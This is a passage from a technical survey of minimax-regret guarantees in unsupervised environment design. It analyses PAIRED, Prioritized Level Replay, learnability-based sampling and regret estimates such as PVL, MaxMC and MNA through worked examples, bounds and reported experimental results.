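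A student could fail the 230-step maze every time without exceeding the ceiling on regret. In a variant by Mead and colleagues, a locked door may block the route, so the student must first fetch a key. The key and door carry no separate reward. When the detour is long, it lowers the best possible return and so the regret from failing, which means the ceiling protects least against failure in the mazes that demand the extra skill.

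In January 2026 Mead and colleagues still cited the result that an equilibrium student can solve every solvable level. They state it without qualification in their introduction, then add in the background section that the environment must satisfy the reward conditions of the PAIRED paper. Later they describe those conditions as requiring that no return on an unsolvable level exceed the lowest return on a solved one. Their mazes meet that requirement, since the highest return on an unsolvable maze is 0 and the lowest on a solved one is 0.1. But the mazes use the same reward formula as the PAIRED mazes, so they fail the stronger condition on the width of the gap, and Theorem 1 does not cover them.

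A developer who wants the theorem to apply could drop the bonus for speed and give a reward of 1 for any success. In the maze with the unequal corridors, trying the short one first would then have zero regret if there were no discounting, and the equilibrium student would always reach the goal. But discounting makes early success worth more than late success, even if the reward is flat. With a discount factor of 0.995, which both Beukman and colleagues and Mead and colleagues use in their mazes, a reward of 1 is worth only about 0.29 after 250 steps. The values of successes would then span about 0.7, while the gap between the slowest success and failure would be 0.29, so the condition would still fail. The speed bonus also gives the teacher its reason to propose easier mazes before harder ones, so without it the student may find it harder to learn anything on the way to equilibrium.

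### Averages and ties

Because the student's regret is at most R* on every level in Θ, its average regret is also at most R* over any mixture of those levels it meets after training. Its average return can still be poor. For example, suppose levels 1 and 2 of the six-level game make up the whole level space. The minimax-regret student chooses A with probability 0.875 and has a regret of 0.175 on both levels. If 99% of the cases it meets after training are level 1, where B is right, its average return is −0.069 per episode. A student that always chose B would average 0.092.

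The heavy protection against level 2 comes from having no probabilities for the levels. If the developer knew about the 99%, there would be no reason to protect so heavily against it. Similarly, Beukman and colleagues point out that every minimax-regret policy protects against the outcomes with the highest regret, but that those outcomes may be rare, and the policies may differ greatly on the levels the student meets most often.

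Minimax regret also does not distinguish between policies with the same worst-case regret. In the full six-level game, a student must toss a fair coin when it sees the observation shared by levels 5 and 6. On the other two observations, it can use any probability in the last column of the table and still have a worst-case regret of 1. Two such students rank equally even if one has a regret of 0.175 on each of levels 1 to 4 and the other has a regret of 1 on levels 2 and 3. According to Beukman and colleagues, chance and the student's initial settings typically determine which of the tied policies a training run ends with.

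## What remains if training does not reach equilibrium?

A training run usually ends when the developer runs out of time or money, and by then at least one player could probably still gain by changing its strategy. The guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much each player could gain.

### The cost of falling short

Suppose the student could lower its expected regret by at most ε_S by switching to another policy, and the teacher could raise it by at most ε_T by switching to another distribution. The three lines of the exact proof become

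max over θ of Regret_θ(π) ≤ G(π, Λ) + ε_T

G(π, Λ) ≤ G(π_R, Λ) + ε_S

G(π_R, Λ) ≤ R*

where π_R is a minimax-regret policy. The first line holds because the teacher could switch to the student's worst level, and the second because the student could switch to π_R. The third holds for the same reason as in the exact proof. Together they give

max over θ of Regret_θ(π) ≤ R* + ε_S + ε_T

If neither player can gain more than ε, the student's worst-case regret is therefore at most R* + 2ε.

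In the T-mazes, where R* is 1, suppose the student turns left with probability 0.6 and the teacher proposes the two mazes equally often. The student cannot lower its regret against this teacher by changing its policy, but the teacher could raise the regret from 1 to 1.2 by always proposing the maze with the goal on the right. The bound is 1.2, which equals the student's worst-case regret.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the student tosses a fair coin while the teacher proposes the left-hand maze 90% of the time, the student could cut its expected regret from 1 to 0.2 by always turning left. The bound is then 1.8, even though the student's coin toss is already a minimax-regret policy.

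Small gains can matter on levels where the best return is low. In the grid mazes, solving a maze that needs 200 steps earns at most 0.28. If R* is 0.25, a student at exact equilibrium must sometimes solve such a maze, but with ε at 0.015 the ceiling on regret rises to 0.28, and the student may fail every time. The guarantee of certain success under a flat reward also weakens. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and R* is zero, the student may fail in up to 2ε of its attempts, or one in ten for ε = 0.05.

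### Why ε is hard to measure

When the two gains are added together, the expected regret G(π, Λ) cancels out:

ε_S + ε_T = max over θ of Regret_θ(π) − min over π′ of G(π′, Λ)

To calculate the first term, a developer must find the student's worst level among more than 10^40 mazes and know the best possible return on it. To calculate the second, they need an optimal policy for the teacher's current distribution. They could train a new student against the frozen teacher, but they would have to know that no other policy was better than that student's.

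An incomplete search underestimates the sum. If the search misses the worst level, the first term is too low, and if the fresh student is not optimal, the second is too high. The guarantee requires an upper bound on ε, but these searches give lower bounds. A fresh student that fails to improve on the old one may have got stuck in the same place.

### When the student also trains on random levels

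A method's design can cause part of the shortfall, and a developer can bound that part without any search. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of random levels on which the student appears to have the most to learn. For each episode, it replays a level from the buffer with probability p and otherwise draws a new random level. The student learns from both kinds of episode, so it optimises for a mixture of replayed and new levels that a regret-maximising teacher would not choose.

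*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) models this as a dual curriculum game with one student and two teachers. The first teacher chooses the level with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The student's payoff is its expected return over both teachers' levels. Neither teacher's choice affects the other's payoff, so each plays its own best response to the student.

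Their Theorem 1 compares an equilibrium of this game with ordinary games that have one teacher. Let B be the largest difference between the two teachers' payoffs. If the student faces the combined distribution of levels, neither player can gain more than

- 2Bp(1 − p), if the single teacher's payoff is the weighted average of the two;
- 2B(1 − p), if it is the first teacher's payoff;
- 2Bp, if it is the second teacher's payoff.

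Corollary 1 applies the theorem to PLR. The first teacher, the curator, maximises true regret, and the second draws levels at random. If all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the student can gain at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) by specialising in the curator's levels. The curator is already playing its best response, so there is no second shortfall to add, and

max over θ of Regret_θ(π) ≤ R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

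The inequality in the paper's printed formula is reversed. The formula gives R* − 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) as a lower bound on the student's worst-case regret, which is true of every policy because no policy has a worst-case regret below R*. The paper's prose and proof both concern the upper bound given here.

When returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound allows regret to exceed R* by up to 2(1 − p), where p is the replay probability. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous when 2(1 − p) is at least 1 − R*, or equivalently when p is at most (1 + R*)/2. It is therefore vacuous for any p up to 0.5, and up to 0.75 if R* is 0.5.

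A short argument gives a tighter bound. Let M be the student's worst-case regret. At equilibrium the curator proposes only levels with regret M, and regret on the random levels is at least zero, so the student's average regret in training is at least pM. A minimax-regret policy would average at most R* on the same levels. Since the student is playing a best response to them, it cannot average more than that either. Hence pM ≤ R*, or

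M ≤ R*/p

If one policy is best on every level, R* and M are both zero, and ordinary PLR has the full guarantee at equilibrium for any p above zero. Random training levels do harm only when some regret is irreducible.

### How much harm can random levels do?

Jiang and colleagues construct a game to show that the excess can grow in proportion to 1 − p. The table gives a version with 100 levels, a replay probability of 0.5 and returns between 0 and 1.

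| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Return on each of the other 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Compromise 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The minimax-regret student chooses between the two specialists with equal probability. Its regret is 0.5 on levels 1 and 2 and 0.26 on the rest. No mixture can achieve a lower maximum regret, because each policy's returns on levels 1 and 2 add up to at most 1.

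Suppose the curator proposes levels 1 and 2 equally often, while the random teacher draws from all 100. Either specialist averages 0.5 on the curator's levels but only 0.01 on the random ones, for an overall average of 0.255. Either compromise averages 0.26 on both. The student therefore does better with the compromises, and if it chooses between them with equal probability, its regret is 0.74 on levels 1 and 2 and zero elsewhere. The curator cannot gain by changing its levels, so this is an equilibrium. The student's worst-case regret is 0.24 above the minimum.

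The next table compares the bounds on the excess with the excess this kind of game can produce. R* is 0.5 throughout, and with enough levels the example can get arbitrarily close to the values in the last column.

| Replay probability | Bound from Corollary 1 | Bound from R*/p | Excess in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.025 |

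### Training on less data

Both bounds on the excess fall to zero as p approaches 1. But if PLR only replayed stored levels, no new ones would enter the buffer. Jiang and colleagues solve this by separating the search for levels from the training. Their method, PLR⊥ or Robust PLR, still draws random levels and lets the student attempt them, but only to score them. Levels that score highly enough enter the buffer, and the student updates its policy only on replayed levels. All of the student's training levels therefore come from the curator, which corresponds to p = 1 in the corollary, even though the method may still spend half its episodes on random levels.

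The exact guarantee follows if the curator always proposes levels with the highest true regret. The practical curator instead uses an estimate of regret and also gives some weight to levels it has not replayed recently. Jiang and colleagues set this weight to 30% in mazes and 70% in a car-racing task. Even if the remaining weight went entirely to the student's worst levels, the argument above would guarantee only a bound of R*/0.7 in the mazes and R*/0.3 in the racing task. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the levels not replayed recently also had to score highly to enter the buffer.

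Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods using a replay probability of 0.5, 10 training runs each, and the same scoring rule within each task. In the maze task, students trained on levels with up to 25 walls and were tested on eight kinds of maze, mostly larger or more intricate. In the racing task, students trained on random closed tracks and then drove 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The table gives the 2021 results, with standard errors.

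| Method | Mean return on test mazes | Mean return on Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 341 ± 22 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 19 ± 15 |
| PLR | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 408 ± 12 |
| PLR⊥, same number of steps | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 534 ± 7 |
| PLR⊥, twice as many steps | 0.7 ± 0.1 | not reported |

The racing result is clearer than the maze result. PLR⊥ had a higher mean than PLR on every track, though by only one point on the Dutch track, and it learned from half as much data. The overall difference was significant at p < 0.001. In the mazes, the reported significant difference (p < 0.05) comes from comparing the methods after the same number of policy updates, which took 500 million steps for PLR⊥ and 250 million for PLR. After equal numbers of steps, the two averages are within their standard errors. With up to 50 walls, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved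 nearly every test maze, so that setting does not show which method is better.

These results fit the theory but do not test it directly. Jiang and colleagues measured returns on tracks outside the training level space, but not how close either method came to equilibrium or to R*. At a replay probability of 0.5, the corollary is vacuous, so it did not predict that ordinary PLR would do worse.

In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, however, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) report that methods which select high-scoring levels usually work best when the student also trains on some unselected ones. Random levels may help the student learn even if they would bias it at equilibrium.

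### Why training may circle the equilibrium

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that their results describe the student at equilibrium and do not show that training reaches one. In matching pennies, one of the simplest zero-sum games, ordinary gradient training moves away from the equilibrium. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The T-mazes have the same structure, since the student does better when it turns to the side with the goal and the teacher does better when the student turns to the other side.

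Let a be the student's probability of turning left minus one half, and b the teacher's probability of proposing the left-hand maze minus one half. The equilibrium is at a = b = 0, and the expected regret is

G = 1 − 4ab

If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the student moves to lower G and the teacher to raise it:

a_new = a + 4ηb

b_new = b − 4ηa

Squaring and adding the two lines gives

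a_new² + b_new² = (1 + 16η²)(a² + b²)

The factor is greater than 1, so every step moves the pair further from equilibrium. With η = 0.05, the distance grows by about 2% per step. If the student starts at a probability of 0.6 and the teacher at 0.5, they complete a loop in about 32 steps, and one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1 in under 90 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it.

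Jiang and colleagues saw mild circling of this kind with PAIRED in their mazes. The generator's reward fell as the protagonist adapted, then recovered when the generator found new layouts that favoured the antagonist. In their racing runs, the generator instead exploited the antagonist's advantage so heavily that the protagonist lost the ability to drive even simple tracks. Adding replay repaired much but not all of the damage.

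### Averaging over past students

While the players' strategies cycle, the student's average probability of turning left stays near one half. This is an example of a standard result for finite zero-sum games. If each player adjusts its probabilities by suitably small gradient steps, its average strategy over a long run approaches an equilibrium strategy, even when its latest strategy does not.

Developers normally deploy the latest student, known as the last iterate. In the T-mazes, that student could turn left 95% of the time, with a worst-case regret of 1.9. To deploy the average instead, they would have to save the student at many points in training and draw one of the saved copies at random for each episode. Averaging the weights of the saved networks would not be equivalent, because a network's behaviour is not linear in its weights.

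Equal shares for all the saved copies are not the only option. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, keep a population of policies and an archive of levels, and calculate the equilibrium mixture for the two sets. A large language model, GPT-5.2, writes both the policies and the levels as Python programs. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several candidate policies for the newest level, and the system keeps the one that does best.
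2. The system runs every policy on every level for 100 episodes and enters the success rates in a payoff table.
3. It computes the mixture of policies whose lowest expected success rate over the archived levels is highest.
4. The model writes several new levels, and the system adds the one on which this mixture does worst.

The payoff is therefore a return, not regret, and the mixture follows the maximin rule. Sygkounas and colleagues leave minimax regret to future work. They restrict the level designer to helper functions that keep each level feasible, so that it can't propose impossible tasks. If some policy can always succeed at each level, the best success rate is always 1, so regret is 1 minus the success rate, and maximin and minimax regret select the same mixtures. The two rules can differ in the driving simulator, where even the best policy might sometimes fail because other drivers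 brake abruptly or run red lights.

Because the table is finite, the system can solve for an equilibrium directly, which stops the circling. Within the table, ε is then close to zero, apart from sampling error in the success rates. But ε in the full game depends on policies and levels that the language model has not written, and a harder level may exist even if a fourth step fails to find one.

In mazes, two-dimensional navigation and driving, the newest policy did worse on some earlier levels, while the equilibrium mixture kept more of its performance across the archive. This main comparison comes from one run, because each run generates its own archive. Sygkounas and colleagues also tested two runs on standard levels that were easier than the evolved ones. The newest policy and the equilibrium mixture both succeeded every time on three standard mazes. In an unfamiliar simulated town, the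 equilibrium mixture succeeded 71% of the time, the newest policy 62% and an equal mixture of all policies 13%. The standard deviations were 5 percentage points for the equilibrium mixture and 9 for the newest policy, so two runs are too few to establish a difference between them. The equal mixture's poor result suggests that a population of policies needs well-chosen weights.

### Can a neural student be sure to converge?

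A neural student faces a further obstacle because its expected regret is not linear in its weights. Monette and colleagues object that the payoff table in the original theory of PAIRED does not describe how the method trains. With a table, a student that cannot improve through small changes to its probabilities is already playing a best response, but a neural network can be far from a best response even when no small change to its weights would improve it. PAIRED's generator is also a neural network, so it has the same problem.

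Their framework removes the problem on the teacher's side. It replaces the generator with a list of N levels, and the teacher directly adjusts the probability y_i of each level. With x for the student's weights, the objective is

min over x, max over y of [ Σ_i y_i Regret_i(π_x) + αH(y) ]

where H(y) = −Σ_i y_i log y_i is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. Entropy is highest when all levels are equally likely, so the second term rewards the teacher for spreading its choices, and α sets how much. It also gives the teacher a single best response to each student, which gradient steps can find from any starting point.

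Without further restrictions, that best response makes each y_i proportional to exp(Regret_i/α). The student then minimises a smoothed version of its worst-case regret, which exceeds the true value by at most α log N. Even a student that minimises this smoothed version perfectly could therefore have a worst-case regret up to α log N above the minimum for the list. With 4,000 levels and α = 0.032, the settings for the regret version in mazes, this limit is about 0.27 on a scale where the best return is at most 1. Lowering α reduces the limit but slows the guaranteed rate of convergence.

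The convergence theorem makes these assumptions:

- The list of levels is finite and fixed, episodes have a maximum length, and states and rewards are bounded.
- The student explores, so that its action probabilities never fall to zero, and its policy changes smoothly with its weights.
- The teacher gives every level at least a small minimum probability.
- The teacher's learning rate is much higher than the student's, so the teacher can stay close to its best response.

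Under these conditions, for any tolerance δ, training produces at least one student for which the gradient of the smoothed worst-case objective is smaller than δ. This is a best-iterate guarantee, so that student may not be the last one. Monette and colleagues leave last-iterate convergence to future work. Their upper bound on the number of iterations contains a term proportional to 1/δ⁴, so halving a small tolerance can multiply the bound by 16.

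Such a student and the teacher's best response form an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium. Neither player can improve much by following its gradient, but the student may still be able to improve greatly by moving to distant weights. In the earlier bound, the theorem makes ε_T small, apart from the effect of smoothing, but does not bound ε_S.

A single level with two actions shows how large ε_S can be. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Suppose the student chooses the right action with probability 0.01 + 0.98/(1 + e^(−x)), which guarantees some exploration. At x = −10, it chooses the right action about 1% of the time, so its regret is about 0.99. The gradient there is about 0.00004, so with a tolerance of 0.0001 the student already counts as converged. The minimax-regret student in this policy class has a very large positive x and a regret of about 0.01. The theorem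 therefore does not show that its student is minimax-regret, even on the fixed list of levels.

Monette and colleagues departed from the theorem in their experiments because the theoretical version performed worse. They trained the student with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and often replaced low-scoring levels on the list with new ones. They tested the method with 10 runs on each of three benchmarks: mazes with 60 walls, the more varied XLand-Minigrid tasks, and Craftax, a survival game. They could calculate true regret only in the mazes. There, the version that maximised regret clearly outperformed the alternatives on the worst few percent of solvable levels, the closest of their tests to the worst-case guarantee.

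The improvement over earlier methods was largest in XLand-Minigrid, but it appeared only when the teacher scored levels by learnability, which favours levels that the student solves about half the time. The game is not zero-sum under this score, so the convergence theorem does not apply. The XLand-Minigrid experiments also set α to zero, which removes the entropy term that the proof requires.

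## What remains if regret is only estimated?

So far the teacher's reward has been the student's true regret. To calculate it, a developer needs to know the best possible return on every level the teacher might propose. In a grid maze, a shortest-path search finds this quickly, but on most tasks the developer would have to find an optimal policy for each level separately, which can be harder than training the student.

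Practical teachers therefore maximise a score that stands in for regret, and the guarantee weakens according to how wrong that score can be.

### A bound for inaccurate scores

Let s_θ(π) be the teacher's score for policy π on level θ, and suppose it is within δ of the true regret for every policy and level. Take an equilibrium (π, Λ) in which the teacher maximises its expected score and the student maximises its actual return. With π_R for a minimax-regret policy, as before,

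max over θ of Regret_θ(π) ≤ max over θ of s_θ(π) + δ

max over θ of s_θ(π) = E over θ ~ Λ of s_θ(π)

E over θ ~ Λ of s_θ(π) ≤ G(π, Λ) + δ

G(π, Λ) ≤ G(π_R, Λ) ≤ R*

The first and third lines use the accuracy of the score. The second holds because the teacher proposes only levels with the highest score, and the fourth because the student is playing a best response to those levels. Together they give

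max over θ of Regret_θ(π) ≤ R* + 2δ

If the players also stop short of equilibrium, the shortfalls from the previous section add to this figure, with the teacher's shortfall measured in score. Theorem 1 of Jiang and colleagues contains the same figure as a special case, in which a teacher that maximises the score chooses every level and the pair is within 2δ of an equilibrium of the true regret game.

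The error counts twice because the score can be too low on the student's worst level and too high on the levels the teacher proposes instead. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the student can tell two rooms apart. Its regret is 0 in the first room and 0.2 in the second, but the score is 0.1 for both. If the teacher always proposes the first room, it gains nothing by switching, and the student gains nothing by improving in a room it never sees. This is an equilibrium with a worst-case regret of 0.2, although R* is zero.

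A score that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because it leaves the teacher's choices unchanged. If the score is never too high, the δ in the third line can be dropped, and the bound improves to R* + δ.

### Three scores in use

PAIRED estimates regret by subtracting the student's return from the antagonist's. If both returns are true averages, this estimate cannot exceed the true regret, because the antagonist cannot beat the best possible return. An antagonist within δ of the best return on every level would therefore give the R* + δ bound, provided it and the generator coordinate as Theorem 2 of the PAIRED paper requires. In practice, Dennis and colleagues let both agents attempt each level several times and subtract the student's average return from the antagonist's best. They found that this reduced noise in the teacher's reward, but the resulting estimate can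 exceed the true regret on levels with random outcomes, because the antagonist's best attempt may have been lucky.

The other two scores use the student's value function V and need no antagonist. V is the student's learned prediction of the return it will earn from the current point on. Jiang and colleagues proposed both scores as estimates of regret for PLR.

Positive value loss (PVL) measures how far the student exceeds its own predictions. The surprise at step t is e_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t), where o_t is the observation, and over an episode of T steps

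PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} e_k, 0 )

where λ, between 0 and 1, makes later surprises count for less. PVL errs low on a level that the student always fails and expects to fail, because nothing there exceeds the prediction. It can err high where good luck produces pleasant surprises. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the estimate highly biased, since it depends on a policy that may be far from optimal.

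Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return R_max that the student has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

MaxMC's estimate of the best achievable return is too low until the student has had at least one good attempt at the level, and too high if its best attempt was lucky. Errors in the student's value estimate V also affect the score, so a student that is overconfident about a level lowers that level's MaxMC score.

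### A coin that no student can beat

If a level lasts one step and a fair coin toss sets the reward to +1 or −1, whatever the student does, then every policy has an expected return of 0 and true regret is 0. If the value function correctly predicts 0, the student receives 1 more than predicted half the time and 1 less the other half. PVL counts the shortfall as zero, so it averages 0.5. Once the student has received a reward of +1, R_max is 1 and MaxMC is 1 for the rest of training.

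Suppose the teacher can also propose a level where the right action always earns 1 and the wrong one always loses 1. If the student chooses correctly 10% of the time, its expected return is −0.8 and its regret is 1.8. When the student predicts that return correctly, PVL is only 0.18, so a teacher that maximises PVL proposes the coin. MaxMC gives the correct 1.8, but this score falls as the student improves, and once the student is right more than half the time, the coin scores higher. The teacher can then propose the coin forever while the student still has a regret of nearly 1 on a level it could master.

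### Levels the student has never solved

Besides random outcomes, limited exploration is an obstacle to a uniform δ. For example, a student may never have left the first room of two mazes, one with a route to the goal around the next corner and the other with the goal walled off. The student's attempts look identical in both, so any score computed only from those attempts must be the same. But regret is zero in the sealed maze and equals the best possible return U* in the solvable one, so the score must be wrong by at least U*/2 in one of them. Therefore 2δ is at least U*, and the bound allows the student to fail the solvable maze every time.

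The missing information is about what some other policy could do, so better value functions would not provide it. A developer can get it from an antagonist, a shortest-path search or a list of levels known to be solvable.

### Which levels do the scores select?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested PVL and MaxMC in JaxNav, a simulated task in which a robot navigates to a goal using laser distance readings. They took a student trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the scores tracked regret, they should have been highest on the solvable levels where the student usually failed. MaxMC instead rose slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with how inconsistently the student performed, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as highly as useful ones.

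Rutherford and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the scores correlate with success rate and not with regret. That is strongly worded for a slight correlation measured on one trained student. The contents of the replay buffers are more persuasive evidence. The next table gives averages over training from three runs. ACCEL is a version of PLR that also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels, and SFL is Rutherford and colleagues' method. A level's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on that level.

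| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random levels sampled by SFL | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The student could already solve most of the levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers, and the buffers' levels had hardly higher learnability than random levels. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return accurately.

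### Sampling for learnability

Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the alternative from Rutherford and colleagues, scores levels by learnability instead of estimated regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. It is zero on levels the student always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 on levels the student solves half the time. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome.

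SFL alternates between two stages:

1. It draws several thousand random levels, runs the student on them without training, and stores those with the highest learnability.
2. It trains the student for a fixed number of updates on levels drawn uniformly from this store, usually mixed with new random ones, and then builds a new store.

By default, the method samples 5,000 levels, keeps 1,000 and refreshes the store every 50 updates, with random levels making up half the training. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues kept 100 levels and trained only on those. The extra attempts take little time when a simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel. In their grid mazes, finding learnable levels took 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second training cycle.

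### Testing on the worst fraction of levels

Earlier studies usually tested students on a handful of hand-drawn mazes, which provides little evidence about a guarantee for the worst level. Rutherford and colleagues instead sample 10,000 random solvable levels, run the student 10 times on each, and select the α% on which it did worst. They then run it again on those levels and report the average success rate. Reusing the first results would make the estimate too pessimistic, because some levels fall in the worst group only through bad luck. The measure resembles conditional value at risk (CVaR), which in finance is the average loss over the worst few percent of outcomes.

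Each student faces its own worst levels, as in the theorem. But the worst 1% of 10,000 levels is 100 levels, and an average over them can hide a complete failure on a few. Random sampling will also rarely produce a level with an unusual structure.

In JaxNav with one robot, SFL was more robust than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation over a wide range of α, though all methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels. In the grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-drawn tests, but SFL was clearly better on the worst levels. It also outperformed the other methods tested in JaxNav with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid, where the comparison did not include ACCEL. These results come from 10 training runs for the single-robot and maze tasks and five for the others. When the test mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, SFL's advantage disappeared, and the versions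 of PLR and ACCEL that train only on stored levels were slightly ahead on the very worst levels.

Two further experiments help separate regret from its estimates. In one, Rutherford and colleagues kept SFL's procedure but scored levels by 1 − p and sampled only solvable ones. In a task where only success matters, 1 − p on a solvable level is close to true regret. This "perfect regret" matched SFL in single-robot JaxNav on the worst levels and the hand-drawn tests. It performed poorly when unsolvable levels were included, because they received the highest scores. In the other experiment, PLR and ACCEL improved when learnability replaced MaxMC as their score. Both results suggest that the estimates caused much of the trouble.

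These results do not show that regret is always the better target. Rutherford and colleagues also tried a score that excludes levels the student always or never solves and favours the hardest of the rest, as regret would. It performed about as well as learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

### What learnability gives up

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and each level is deterministic and solvable. The student's regret on a level is then 1 − p, and learnability falls short of it by

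(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)²

The gap is small on levels the student nearly always solves, but it reaches 1 on levels the student never solves. Since regret can't exceed 1 here, the bound for inaccurate scores doesn't rule out any possible value of regret.

The T-mazes show that the guarantee itself fails, not just this proof of it. If the student always turns left and the teacher always proposes the maze with the goal on the left, the student cannot do better. Neither can the teacher, because the student's success rate is 1 in one maze and 0 in the other, so learnability is zero in both. The pair is therefore an equilibrium with a worst-case regret of 2, whereas R* is 1. A teacher that maximised true regret would switch to the other maze.

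At equilibrium, a learnability teacher ensures only that no level has higher learnability than those it proposes. If that maximum is zero, the student either always or never solves each level, and the teacher's reward does not favour success over failure. Including random levels in training may help, since the student keeps meeting levels it fails, but any protection then comes from the random levels and depends on how often they occur.

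### A regret estimate from 2026

In January 2026, Mead and colleagues returned to estimating regret. They object that PVL rewards levels where the student does better than expected, although the student is more likely to do worse than expected on hard levels. MaxMC needs at least one good attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Learnability takes many attempts to measure and uses only the outcome of each one.

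Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), starts from a lower bound on the best possible return. Suppose the level is deterministic and V is exactly right. If the student reaches state s_k after k steps, another policy could repeat those steps and then continue as the student normally would. Therefore

U*_θ ≥ max over k of [ Σ_{j<k} γ^j r_j + γ^k V(s_k) ]

Subtracting V(s_0), the student's expected return from the start, gives a lower bound on regret. For example, a student might expect 0.5 at the start, reach a junction from which it expects 0.8, and then fail. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

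The score that Mead and colleagues use in training differs from this bound. It compares the best outcome predicted along the way with the actual outcome over the following steps, averages this comparison over many starting points and lengths, and relies on a learned V that may be too high. To avoid rewarding impossible levels, they set the score to zero on any level the student has never solved.

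A small calculation shows why MNA might pick out hard levels more reliably than PVL. Suppose five solvable one-step levels pay 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value function does not yet distinguish them, so it predicts the student's average over the five, 0.5, for each. The MNA column assumes that the score gives almost all its weight to complete episodes.

| Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability | MNA |
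|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

PVL rises with the success rate, much as Rutherford and colleagues' buffers would suggest. MNA is half the true regret on every level the student has ever solved. On the last level, where regret is highest, none of the four scores is above zero. If the predictions were accurate, PVL and MNA would be almost equal on one-step levels, because outcomes above and below the prediction would balance out. MNA is no better on the coin-flip level, where it averages nearly 0.5, because its lower bound assumes a deterministic level.

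Mead and colleagues compared the scores over eight training runs on hand-designed mazes. MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. In mazes where the student must fetch a key to open a door, PLR did extremely badly with PVL or MaxMC, and SFL did poorly. PLR with MNA did best among the replay methods. Few random mazes require the key, so if a score misses those mazes, the student has little reason to learn about keys. A generator trained on MNA, which builds each maze as the student explores it, did better still but took about four times as long to train. These tests measure average performance on chosen mazes, so they don't show whether MNA improves the worst case.

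### Regret or learnability?

Several projects in 2026 nevertheless used learnability. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a viable alternative because driving rewards usually follow rare events, such as a collision or an arrival, which make regret estimates noisy. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses it to check whether a replay buffer holds levels near the limit of the student's ability.

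Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, cite Rutherford and colleagues' findings as their reason for adopting learnability. Their system, DiCode, has a language model write new versions of the survival game Craftax as programs. It uses learnability to choose which earlier levels the model should build on and which the student should replay. Over eight runs, students reached a mean return of 48.55 in the standard game. The best comparison method, the same agent trained without a curriculum, reached 41.59, so SFL did not beat ordinary training here. However, SFL could only choose among random maps and used part of its budget to score them.

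When Mitsides and colleagues chose the earlier levels at random instead, the mean return fell only to 46.44, but success against one late-game enemy dropped from 14.7% to 0.6%. Learnability therefore seems to have mattered most for the hardest skills. Mitsides and colleagues also acknowledge the coin-flip problem, in which a level whose outcome depends on luck can keep a success rate near one half indefinitely, so the system will keep proposing it. They suggest adding a measure of how fast the success rate is changing, which would be zero for a coin flip.

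A developer can measure learnability from the student's successes and failures, without an antagonist or an accurate value function, and using it has produced robust students in several tasks. *PACE* (2026) also objects to regret itself, because high regret reflects what an optimal agent could gain on a level and may therefore favour levels far beyond the student's current ability. It proposes scoring levels by how much training on them changes the student's parameters. Even exact regret can hold a student back when some of that regret is irreducible.

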